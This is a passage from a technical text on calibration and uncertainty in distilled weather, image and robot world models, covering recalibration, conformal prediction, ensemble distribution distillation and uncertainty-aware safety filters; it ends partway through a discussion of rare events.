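GenCast's sampler corrects for overconfidence by adding slightly too much noise during refinement. Without that noise, its forecasts are too alike and its CRPS is 0.57% worse. When Jacq and colleagues tried the same correction on the tuned student, the student's spread did not improve and its advantage in CRPS fell from 0.82% to 0.11%. A setting that calibrates the teacher can fail on the student, so engineers have to retest it after distilling.

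### Guidance as a control for spread

The guidance strength that made dice unfair in the video models can also be used to calibrate a forecast. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) used a teacher that advances the weather six hours at a time and produces a single future for each starting state. They simulated about 15,000 years of weather with it and used about 11,000 of those years to train diffusion students that forecast a distant date directly. The day-7 student replaces 28 teacher steps, and the week-4 student replaces more than a hundred.

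With guidance strength $w = 0$, the day-7 student's forecasts did not depend on the current weather and varied as widely as the climate does. As $w$ rose, the spread narrowed. Near $w = 1$, the spread-skill ratio was about one and CRPS was lowest. Above 1, the forecasts became overconfident and less accurate.

A Gaussian example shows why both happen together. Suppose the correct forecast for a temperature anomaly is $\mathcal N(\mu, s^2)$, and the climate has a mean of zero and twice the standard deviation. Idealised guidance gives a forecast with

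$$\text{variance} = \frac{s^2}{w + (1-w)/4}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{w\,\mu}{w + (1-w)/4}$$

At $w = 2$, the standard deviation falls to 0.76 times the correct value and the mean overshoots by 14%. At $w = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 1.26 times the correct value and the mean reaches only 80% of the anomaly. Adjusting the spread through guidance after training therefore takes little compute, but it also shifts the mean. Because the same $w$ applies to every state, guidance can't widen the forecasts on ice without also changing those on dry ground.

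The student was better calibrated than its teacher. Martin and colleagues built sets of teacher forecasts by perturbing the starting state, and these were overconfident at every perturbation size they tried. The student had learned a range of outcomes from thousands of simulated years, but it lost some accuracy at longer range. For temperature over land four weeks ahead, its CRPS (lower is better) was 1.18 kelvin, compared with 1.15 for the teacher's set and 1.16 for using past years as the forecast.

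All of these scores come from a test that used additional simulations from the teacher in place of real outcomes, so they don't show how well calibrated the student is in the real world.

### What classifiers pass on

Studies of classifiers measure the transfer from teacher to student more directly, although predicting a label is far simpler than predicting a future state. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The table gives the part of the classifiers' calibration error that comes from overconfidence, in percentage points. For the last two columns, they first applied temperature scaling to the teacher, which divides its raw scores by a constant, here 1.5. This softens the teacher's probabilities without changing which class ranks highest.

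| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student | Softened teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

When teacher and student had similar architectures, the student was about as overconfident as its teacher. The ShuffleNet student, whose architecture differed from its teacher's, was much more overconfident than its teacher. It was right 73% of the time, with an average confidence of about 90%. Softening the teacher's predictions reduced overconfidence in both students and slightly raised their accuracy, but the ShuffleNet student remained far more overconfident than its teacher. Two pairs are too few to establish that architecture is the cause, but they do show that a well-calibrated teacher doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*,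 likewise warns that standard distillation can transfer accuracy without calibration.

The standard distillation loss measures how closely the student matches both the teacher's probabilities and the recorded labels. A student that matched the true probabilities exactly would be calibrated, but several things prevent an exact match.

Recorded labels give one outcome a probability of 100%. A student that memorises its training examples learns to be equally certain, and giving the labels more weight strengthens this effect. WestWorld trained its student with nine-tenths of the weight on recorded outcomes, so the student's confidence on new trajectories is worth checking.

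The matching loss can also miss large relative errors in small probabilities. Kim and colleagues followed common practice and compared teacher and student at a temperature of 4, which makes both sets of probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher gives "safe" 98.2% and "fall" 1.8%. At a temperature of 4, these become 73% and 27%. If the student reaches 76% and 24%, the loss is small, but at normal temperature the student's chance of a fall is 1.0%, little more than half the teacher's.

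Calibration also depends on what the student is trained to match. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) examines small language models and finds that students trained only on the teacher's top choice become calibrated to that choice, while students trained on the teacher's full distribution do not. This is not a flaw in the second group, because if the teacher gives its most likely word 60%, a faithful student should also give it 60%, even though that word is always the teacher's top choice. For a world model, a student trained only on the teacher's single most likely future could be very well calibrated to the teacher's top choice but badly calibrated to what will happen.

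An overconfident teacher makes all of this worse. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained the teacher, a text classifier, to be less certain on hard or misclassified examples. When the teacher's top answer was wrong, they also moved some of its probability to the correct answer before distilling. On a task of sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types, their student's calibration error on wrong answers was 0.28, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for three other distillation methods. The advantage disappeared on a news task with only four topics, where the error was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the best of the other methods.

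Accuracy on wrong answers is zero by definition, so this error is the student's average confidence when wrong, and lowering every confidence would reduce it. But the student's confidence also became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On the banking task, a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 92% of the time, up from 83% with standard distillation. Temperature scaling alone could not produce this improvement for a two-way prediction such as "fall" or "no fall", because it doesn't change how the predictions rank by confidence.

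### Training on CRPS without a teacher

If CRPS training repairs a distilled student, an engineer might use it from the start, without a teacher. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained a weather model this way, adding random noise as an input so that each pass gives a different forecast. The model produces a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with eight minutes for GenCast on different hardware, and nearly matches GenCast's accuracy. Over 2020, the spread-skill ratio of its 50-member forecasts approached one. The forecasts varied slightly too much in the first day, then became somewhat overconfident before gradually recovering, so even a well-calibrated model needs to be checked at each planning horizon.

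CRPS usually scores one variable at one place, and averaging these scores can miss how variables depend on each other. Suppose each of a robot's two feet has a 10% chance of slipping, and the robot falls only if both slip. A student can predict each foot's chance of slipping correctly and still put the chance of a fall anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how often it predicts both feet slipping together. Bonev and colleagues describe the same problem in weather forecasting, where a physically impossible set of forecasts can still minimise CRPS at each point. They added a second CRPS term that compares patterns at different spatial scales. For a robot, it would make sense for the loss to include the quantity that defines failure, such as the lowest body height during the rollout.

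Rare events have little effect on CRPS, so training on it also does little to preserve them. In the slippery-step example, where the teacher put the chance of a fall at 5%, a student limited to a single Gaussian gets the best CRPS with roughly $\mathcal N(0.1, 1.25)$, which puts the chance of a fall at about 6 in a million. Leaving out an outcome with probability $p$ raises CRPS in proportion to $p^2$, so making the outcome ten times rarer cuts the penalty by a factor of a hundred. Weather models avoid the most severe losses because they can produce distributions of almost any shape. But when capacity or data are too limited, rare outcomes are among the first things lost in CRPS training, and record-breaking weather is difficult even for large models.

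### Recalibrating on real outcomes

Recalibration leaves the student's network alone and corrects its output using outcomes that neither teacher nor student saw in training. If a student's forecasts have 0.6 of the true spread, multiplying each forecast's distance from the average by 1/0.6 restores the right width. For a predicted probability of failure $p$, temperature scaling gives

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}},$$

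where the engineer chooses $T$ to fit the held-out outcomes. With $T = 1.5$, a prediction of 1% becomes 4.5%. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, fit any rising curve from predicted to observed frequency, but they need more data. A robot's errors usually grow along a rollout, so each horizon should have its own correction.

The average forecast may also need correcting. Martin and colleagues fine-tuned their four-week student on real weather from 1980 to 2016 and tested it on 2018 to 2022. They corrected its forecasts by subtracting its average error for the same time of year, measured on the previous 20 years. The scores below compare its CRPS for temperature with that of a forecast made from past years' weather.

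| Region | Fine-tuned student | After subtracting average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 1.0% worse | 6.1% better |
| Land | 11.1% worse | 2.9% worse |

The same correction did not help in the teacher's simulated world, which suggests that it was compensating for the gap between simulation and reality. A robot's student model trained in a physics simulator will probably have a similar gap, and measuring it requires data from the real robot.

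Recalibration should come after distillation, even if the teacher was already calibrated, because the ShuffleNet student lost most of its teacher's calibration. But recalibration can't restore information the student lacks, such as a separate group of slips or the difference between thick and thin ice.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a distribution with a range that contains the outcome at a chosen rate, whatever the quality of the model. Suppose a student predicts a robot's body height $\hat y$ with spread $s$, and an engineer wants a range that holds 99% of the time:

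1. Collect $n$ held-out cases and compute each one's score, $|y - \hat y|/s$.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil 0.99\,(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $q$.
3. For each new case, use the range from $\hat y - qs$ to $\hat y + qs$.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the range contains the outcome at least 99% of the time. With 500 cases, $q$ is the 496th smallest score. The method needs at least 99 cases, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores. It also corrects uniform overconfidence. With Gaussian errors, $q$ would be about 2.6 for a calibrated student and about 4.3 for one that predicts only 0.6 of the true spread.

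For a plan of 40 steps, the engineer should take the largest score in each held-out rollout, so that one rollout counts as one case. Counting each step as a case would exaggerate the amount of data, and the guarantee would cover only individual steps, not the whole plan. A planner can use the resulting ranges as a constraint by rejecting any plan whose range includes a fall. The ranges are less useful for minimising expected loss, which requires a probability for each outcome.

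The worse the student is, the wider its ranges must be to keep the guarantee. Huang points out that small, weak models tend to get ranges too wide to be informative, and a robot will never move if the range for every plan includes a possible fall. His method uses held-out cases to learn how far the small model's probabilities usually lie from a large model's. It then gives each prediction a set of distributions that contains the large model's with a chosen probability. This can produce more informative predictions, but the guarantee covers only agreement with the large model, so any error in the large model's probabilities remains.

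The 99% is also an average over all cases. If a tenth of the held-out cases were on ice and the rest on dry floors, a robot could reach 99% with ranges that always hold on dry floors but hold only 90% of the time on ice. Separate thresholds for each surface solve the problem only if the robot can tell which surface it is on and has enough held-out cases for each.

### The plans a search will find

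A weather forecast does not affect the weather, so a year of ordinary weather is a fair test of whether the forecasts are overconfident. A planner, however, uses the student's predictions to choose its actions, and its search tends to exploit the student's errors. Testing the student on ordinary data may therefore miss overconfidence in the cases the planner selects.

Suppose an engineer tests a student on 10,000 recorded plans, and it predicts a 1% chance of failure for each. 9,900 are ordinary plans, which do fail 1% of the time. The other 100 are shortcuts across wet tiles, which fail 20% of the time. Overall, 1.19% of the plans fail, so the calibration error is only 0.19 percentage points and the student looks well calibrated. Then suppose a planner samples 300 plans per decision from the same mixture and picks the one that scores highest. In 95% of decisions, the sample includes at least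 one shortcut. If shortcuts always score higher than ordinary plans, 19% of the chosen plans fail.

A distilled student also leads its planner into situations that the teacher would have avoided, because small errors of imitation add up over an episode. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents built on language models. Calibration is always relative to some distribution of situations, so an uncertainty estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic wherever the teacher would have succeeded and the student fails. The review found few studies of the problem and concludes that calibration transfer to smaller agents remains largely untested. It is also largely untested for distilled world models inside planners.

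Engineers can reduce the problem by recalibrating on plans that the planner chose while using the student, with a simulator to supply the dangerous outcomes. They may have to repeat this several times, because new probabilities change which plans the planner chooses. But in the example, the student gives ordinary plans and shortcuts the same prediction, so recalibration would replace 1% with 19% for both. The robot would then probably stop moving. The student has to learn to recognise wet tiles before any correction to its probabilities can help.

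## Keeping the signal that the model does not know

Recalibration couldn't separate the wet tiles from ordinary floor, because the student gave both the same prediction. If the training data contain no wet tiles, the student can't learn their true risk, and the planner needs a warning that the predictions there are unreliable. An ensemble can provide that warning. Models trained separately on similar data tend to agree on inputs like that data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. But five models take about five times the computation of one, and the usual way of distilling them into a single network discards the information about their disagreement.

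### What an average leaves out

Suppose a robot plans to drive past a shelf, and five models predict how much clearance it will have: 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 0.2 and 1.8 metres. The mean is 1.6 metres and the standard deviation is 0.71 metres. The planner requires at least 1 metre of clearance and subtracts one standard deviation from the mean as a safety margin. That leaves 0.89 metres, so it rejects the plan. If the planner instead uses a student that has learned only the mean, it gets 1.6 metres with no standard deviation to subtract, and accepts the plan.

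Most ensembles used in planning also predict noise. If member $k$ of $K$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses this sum to replace a whole ensemble with one bell curve during planning. If each model gives the clearance a noise variance of 0.01, the total is 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51.

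In a familiar corridor where people keep walking about, all five models predict a clearance of 1.6 metres with a noise variance of 0.51. The mean and total variance are the same as at the shelf, so a student trained to match only those two numbers gives the same output in both places. Its planner would still reject both plans, but it couldn't use that output to decide whether to wait for people to pass, as it should in the corridor, or to look again or take a different route, as it should at the shelf.

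No analysis of the student's output can recover how much the teachers disagreed, because two ensembles with the same average on every input produce identical training targets and therefore the same student. Training five students on the average doesn't help much either. If the distillation data include the shelf, all five learn to predict 1.6 metres there. Their disagreement shows which inputs the distillation data didn't cover, and these may be very different from the inputs the teachers' data didn't cover.

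Training a separate student for each member would keep the signal but take more compute. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) does something similar with three pairs of small language models that each imitate one large model. The root-mean-square error of its uncertainty estimates was 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the next best method. Its rank correlation was 0.917, no better than the best alternative's 0.918. The method therefore improved the scale of the uncertainty, which a planner needs if it subtracts uncertainty from a clearance or adds it to an objective it minimizes, as with the MOPO penalty.

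### Disagreement between dynamics models

Ensembles have worked well in planning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) trains each member on its own random resample of the recorded data, so that members differ most where data are scarce. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), ensembles of probabilistic models clearly outperformed a single network on every simulated system except a pole balanced on a cart. The computation needed for training and planning grew in proportion to the number of members.

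*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops a rollout when disagreement within it passes a threshold or when the accumulated uncertainty becomes too large. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and did much better than a conventional MPC controller. The rollouts were used to train the robot's control policy, so the result is evidence about the disagreement signal rather than about planning at run time.

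Their argument depends on the models having enough capacity. Large errors then come mainly from missing data, and disagreement is a good sign of it. A distilled student may be too small to predict something that its teachers predict well. If all five teachers agree on a clearance of 0.8 metres and the student predicts 1.6, even a perfect copy of the teachers' disagreement gives no warning. The copied signal covers only what the teachers did not know, so engineers have to measure the student's own errors separately.

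### Distilling the disagreement

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed training the student to predict how the members' predictions are distributed. They worked with classifiers. Suppose five models predict whether a robot will fall. In one situation, all five give a 20% chance. In another, one model gives nearly 100% and the other four give nearly zero. The average is 20% both times, but the mutual information separates them:

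$$\mathcal I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \pi^{(m)}\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(\pi^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $\pi^{(m)}$ is the list of probabilities from model $m$ of $M$, and $H$ is the entropy. The result is zero when all five models give 20%, and about 0.5 nats when one model's prediction contradicts the other four.

The student outputs the parameters $\alpha$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. The relative sizes of the parameters give the average prediction, and their sum $\alpha_0$ sets how tightly the members cluster around it. With an average fall probability of 20%, $\alpha_0 = 1000$ means that the members differ by about one percentage point, and $\alpha_0 = 1$ means that they differ by about 28. The loss penalises the student for giving low probability to what the members predicted:

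$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(\pi^{(m)} \,\big|\, \alpha(x;\phi)\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is an input and $\phi$ stands for the student's parameters. One pass through the trained student then gives a prediction and both kinds of uncertainty.

The table shows results for an ensemble of 100 networks trained on CIFAR-100 images. The last two columns give AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from images in two unfamiliar collections, where random guessing would score 50. The single network and the student trained on the ensemble's average can only use total uncertainty, while the others use epistemic uncertainty.

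| Model | Classification error | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4% | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Ensemble | 26.3% | 81.7 | 88.4 |
| Student of the average | 28.0% | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| Student of the distribution | 27.9% | 77.2 | 83.8 |
| The same, with extra unfamiliar inputs | 28.0% | 80.5 | 86.5 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average prediction classified images more accurately than a single ordinary network but detected unfamiliar ones less well. Someone who checked only accuracy would have judged this distillation a success. Learning the distribution of the ensemble's predictions closed about two thirds of the detection gap between that student and the ensemble, and adding the extra inputs raised this to about nine tenths. With networks trained on TinyImageNet, however, the student trained on the average detected unfamiliar images slightly better than a single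 network did.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not reflect the change in their scale. On CIFAR-10, the student trained to match the distribution of the ensemble's predictions gave unfamiliar images higher uncertainty than the ensemble did. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the limited shapes a Dirichlet distribution can take and to forward KL, which favours a distribution that is too wide over one that misses some members' predictions. A planner that kept the ensemble's uncertainty threshold would therefore stop too often.

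### Why the student needs unfamiliar inputs

The members of an ensemble mostly agree on the data they trained on. A student trained only on those inputs learns to predict low disagreement, and the loss does not determine its output on other inputs.

Malinin and colleagues showed this with points in three spiral arms on a plane, one arm for each class. The student matched the ensemble near the spirals, but farther away, where the ensemble's members disagreed, the student's epistemic uncertainty was low in patches. The researchers then sampled a wide ring of points around the spirals and added the ensemble's predictions for them to the distillation data. This brought the student's uncertainty closer to the ensemble's, and classification error barely changed, from 12.47% to 12.50%.

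Nobody has to label the extra inputs, because the ensemble supplies the targets. To copy disagreement, an engineer could pair recorded states with random actions, or shift the recorded states slightly, and query the ensemble. For a robot, this would avoid having to carry out failing actions, which the CureWM repair required.

The extra inputs should also include states that the planner reaches in its rollouts with the student. A search over hundreds of action sequences is likely to find any region where the student's uncertainty is too low, especially if plans through that region also score well. After each round of distillation, it therefore makes sense to run the planner, query the ensemble on the plans it chose and train the student again. This doesn't help where the teachers agree on a wrong prediction. If all five predict that ice behaves like concrete, more queries about ice will reinforce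 the mistake.

### From labels to clearances

A world model for control usually predicts quantities such as positions and speeds. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, extended the method to these. Each member outputs parameters $z_m$, such as a mean and a variance, and the student predicts a distribution $v$ over those parameters:

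$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log v\big(z_m;\, g_\phi(x)\big)\right],$$

where $g_\phi(x)$ is the student's output. At the shelf, an ideal student using a bell curve would describe the members' mean predictions as $\mathcal N(1.6, 0.5)$. The planner could subtract 0.71 metres as before and reject the plan.

In one experiment, ten small networks learned a noisy sine curve between −3 and 3 and were then distilled into a student on inputs between −5 and 5. The student reproduced both the noise and the networks' growing disagreement outside the original range. A student trained to match the ensemble's overall distribution learned only the total uncertainty. On five standard regression datasets, the distribution-distilled student's average error was close to the ensemble's on most, but its uncertainty was worse at identifying the largest errors on four. On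 three of those four, the student's and ensemble's ranges across repeated runs overlapped, while on the fourth, a wine dataset, the student was clearly worse.

A bell curve also loses the pattern of disagreement among the models. At the shelf, one model in five predicts a clearance below 0.3 metres, but $\mathcal N(1.6, 0.5)$ puts only 3% of its probability there. A cautious planner that uses the lowest prediction would plan for 0.2 metres with the ensemble, but usually for a much larger clearance with samples from the student. If the model with the low prediction is the only one that has learned about a protruding bracket, its prediction matters more than the standard deviation.

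### The trouble with many classes

The original loss fails when there are many possible outputs. Suppose two ensemble members give the correct class probabilities of 60% and 90%, and give an irrelevant class probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. The logarithms differ by 0.4 for the correct class and by 6.9 for the irrelevant one. With 1,000 classes, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one image, training concentrates on these tiny probabilities. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) reports that the original loss did not start converging on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or on translation with 40,000 word pieces. World models can have this problem too. WestWorld uses 256 bins per sensor channel, which is between the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, where the loss worked, and the 1,000 of ImageNet.

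Their fix summarises the ensemble before distillation. For each input, they compute the members' average prediction $\bar\pi$ and estimate how tightly the members cluster:

$$\beta_0 = \frac{C-1}{2\sum_k \bar\pi_k\Big(\ln\bar\pi_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln\pi_k^{(m)}\Big)}, \qquad \beta_k = \bar\pi_k\,\beta_0 + 1$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. More disagreement makes the denominator larger and $\beta_0$ smaller. The student then learns to match the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\beta_k$ by minimizing reverse KL. In the slippery step example, reverse KL made a student drop the slips. This target has only one peak, so it has no separate group to drop, but the summary has already removed any such group, including a single member that disagrees with the rest.

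With this loss, Ryabinin and colleagues distilled ten ImageNet networks into one. On images distorted by noise, blur and similar corruptions, the AUROC for epistemic uncertainty fell only from 77.5 to 76.9. The drop was larger on ImageNet-O, which contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes, chosen because classifiers confidently mistake them for familiar ones. The ensemble scored 62.7 and the student 53.2, little better than guessing. The summary distribution scored 62.9, so the targets still contained the signal, but the student failed to learn it, perhaps because it had trained only on ordinary ImageNet images. In translation from English, the score for detecting French sentences fell from 73.6 to 60.1.

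Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar are also the most dangerous ones for a robot. Clear ice, for example, can look like wet concrete. Heavily distorted images are easier to tell apart from familiar ones, so an engineer who tests the student's warning only on them could easily overestimate how well it works.

### Whether there is anything to distil

Fathullah and Gales (2022) point out in *Self-Distribution Distillation* that the method helps only if the ensemble members disagree and are not all overconfident. They avoid training a separate ensemble by adding random noise just before the last layer of one network. The repeated noisy outputs serve as the ensemble, and the same network learns to predict their distribution.

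A recent negative result fits this condition. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) applied the 2021 version of the method to classifiers that identify network traffic, and the student did not preserve the ensemble's ability to detect unknown kinds of traffic. The ensemble's members disagreed little, and their average detection score was within 0.015 of the ensemble's, so combining them had added almost nothing for a student to learn. The paper therefore does not present the result as a refutation of the method.

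The ensemble is worth testing before it is distilled. If its disagreement doesn't rise on unfamiliar states, or rises no more than a single member's uncertainty does, there is no point in training a student to copy it.

These studies cover images, translation, network traffic, language models and small regression problems. None distils an ensemble of dynamics models and then runs a planner on the student, where errors can accumulate and the search can exploit them. The image results justify trying the method on a robot, but not approving a student without testing it.

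Many large world models are also single networks, with no ensemble to distil. Giving one network several output heads takes less compute than using a full ensemble. *Simulus* (2025) puts four small heads on one world model and uses their disagreement to steer an agent towards unfamiliar situations, where it can collect data. A safety planner could use the same measure to avoid them. However, the heads share features, so if those features don't distinguish ice from concrete, all four heads may make the same wrong prediction.

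### A confidence map for video

Training several copies of a video model with billions of parameters is usually out of the question. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead attach a small network, called a probe, to a single video model that responds to robot actions. Their method is called C³. The probe reads the features in the video model's second-to-last layer, together with the action, and predicts a confidence for each small part of each latent frame:

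$$\hat q = P\big(|\hat x - x^*| \le \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is the generated value, $x^*$ is the value in the real recording and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the user will tolerate. The probe trains on whether each prediction fell within that tolerance, with a loss such as the Brier score that rewards honest probabilities. Its training does not change the video model. A decoder turns the confidences into a heat map, which in one example marked a green object that the model had invented in the robot's gripper.

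The calibration error was 0.073 on the DROID collection of robot recordings. Mei and colleagues also made 50 recordings with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or gripper coverings. The error rose slightly on these, to 0.100, meaning that confidence was off by about ten percentage points on average. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to such conditions.

A well-calibrated map can still miss the worst errors. On DROID, the correlation between confidence and actual error was −0.149, where −1 would be ideal. In a separate comparison, C³ reached −0.36, while the spread among repeated videos from the same model had a correlation of 0.42 with error (for spread, 1 is ideal). Mei and colleagues treat the repeated videos as an approximate ensemble, but these videos show the randomness that one model predicts, not disagreement between models, so the comparison doesn't show how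 C³ would do against a real ensemble. Repeated sampling would also be a poor warning for a DMD student, because if distillation has made all its videos alike, their spread will be small everywhere, whether or not they are accurate.

C³ predicts error from any cause. It marks areas hidden behind the robot's arm as well as unfamiliar objects, so a planner can't use it to determine whether more data would help. This may not matter if the planner only needs to identify unreliable predictions. The paper doesn't report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which an engineer would need to set a stopping rule.

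### Steering away from unreliable futures

UNISafe, the system described in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, adds a real ensemble but keeps it small and separate from the world model. The world model is a version of Dreamer, a latent model that learns from camera images. After training it, the researchers freeze it and train five small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Each network outputs a bell curve $\hat f_k$, and the uncertainty is

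$$u = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_2(\hat f_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

This measure has the same form as mutual information but uses a version of entropy that can be calculated exactly for bell curves. It largely cancels out the noise that all five networks predict, leaving their disagreement.

The warning has to be based on the transition, meaning the state and action together. In one example, a simulated car drives towards a region that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will enter this region, then jump back to a safe place covered by the data. A detector that checks only the final state would miss this. In a test of this kind, a filter based on such a detector recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe.

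The filter combines predicted failures with unreliable predictions in one safety margin:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is negative in a known failure, $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$. The margin is also negative whenever $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. By training inside the world model, the system learns a value for each state, which is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes the best available actions. It also learns a backup policy that keeps the margin as high as possible. The robot's usual controller acts until its next action would lead to a state whose value is too low, and then the backup policy takes over. The backup policy can act before the robot reaches the region where the model is unreliable, while the robot can still avoid it.

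In the main simulated test, run from 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter in the last row uses a measure that mixes epistemic uncertainty with noise. It prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished, because it also avoided places that were merely noisy. A student that keeps only total uncertainty has this problem in practice. UNISafe still failed in a fifth of the attempts, and it overrode the controller about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter based only on recorded failures. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also reduced the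 failure rate when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down.

The conformal threshold doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar hazards, and the researchers don't claim that the whole system is guaranteed to be safe.

### Fitting these warnings to a student

The experiments with C³ and UNISafe used the original world models, not distilled copies. Both methods could probably work with a distilled model, but they would need changes.

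The C³ probe reads one layer of a specific network, so a smaller student needs a new probe. The advantage over distilling an ensemble's disagreement is that the new probe would train on the student's own errors against real recordings, so it could learn where the student copied its teacher badly. Its calibration would still depend on how the student generates video. When Mei and colleagues used a variant of their procedure that gives each frame its own noise level, calibration error rose to about 0.33 because the probe became severely underconfident. Generating video in four steps instead of dozens may be at least as large a change.

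UNISafe's small networks take a latent state and an action as input. If the student keeps the teacher's encoder and replaces only the predictor, these networks can stay as they are. If the student has a new encoder, the engineer has to retrain them on its latent states. In both cases, the engineer also has to recalibrate the threshold. In the car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. A student whose uncertainty values were 0.3 too low would have the same effect.

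Speed may be the harder problem. The world model and UNISafe's ensemble together take up to 0.1 seconds per prediction on a desktop computer. That is fast enough for a slow robot arm, but the walking Go1 had 11 milliseconds to evaluate 1,200 predicted states. The ensemble's five networks are much smaller than the world model, so it would be sensible to try distribution distillation on them. One small network could learn their disagreement, with the planner's own rollouts among its training inputs.

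## Getting rare events into the small model

A warning lets a robot stop where its model is unreliable, but stopping on every wet floor would keep it from doing much of its work. For hazards that engineers already know about, the student should predict the accident itself, at about the right frequency. A student may never predict the accident for one of three reasons. The event may be absent from the teacher's training data. The teacher may be able to predict the event, but the distillation set (the teacher outputs that the student learns from) rarely contains it. Or the student may be too small to learn it along with everything else.

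Three experiments, run in order, tell these problems apart:

1. Start the teacher in states where the accident should happen about 1% of the time and sample 300 futures. A teacher with the right probability would produce no accidents in only 5% of such tests, so a teacher that produces none has probably not learned the event.
2. If the teacher does produce accidents, add a few thousand futures from these states to the distillation set and retrain the same student. If it now predicts accidents, the old set contained too few.
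3. If it still doesn't, train a larger student on the new set with the same loss. If the larger student succeeds, the small one lacked capacity. If both fail, the loss is the likely cause, because reverse KL and similar losses can drop rare outcomes.

### One fall in 10,000 clips

A rare event barely changes the average loss. Suppose a distillation set has 10,000 clips, one of which shows a fall. The student's loss is 0.05 on each ordinary clip and 5 on the fall, which is 100 times worse. The average is

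$$\frac{9{,}999 \times 0.05 + 5}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0505$$

Learning the fall perfectly would lower the total loss by 1%, about as much as cutting the loss on ordinary clips by 1%, which slightly sharper floor textures might achieve. With batches of 64 clips, only about one training batch in 157 contains the fall. Giving the fall a weight of 100 would raise its share of the total loss from 1% to 50%, but would also distort the student's probabilities.

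### Storms the model never saw

Weather models provide the clearest evidence on missing data, because researchers can delete an event from the historical record and train again. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a forerunner of FourCastNet 3. They made five training sets from global weather data for 1979–2015:

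- the full data;
- a set without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all Category 3–5 cyclones and a quarter of the data;
- a control set of the same size that kept those storms;
- two sets without strong storms in one region only, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

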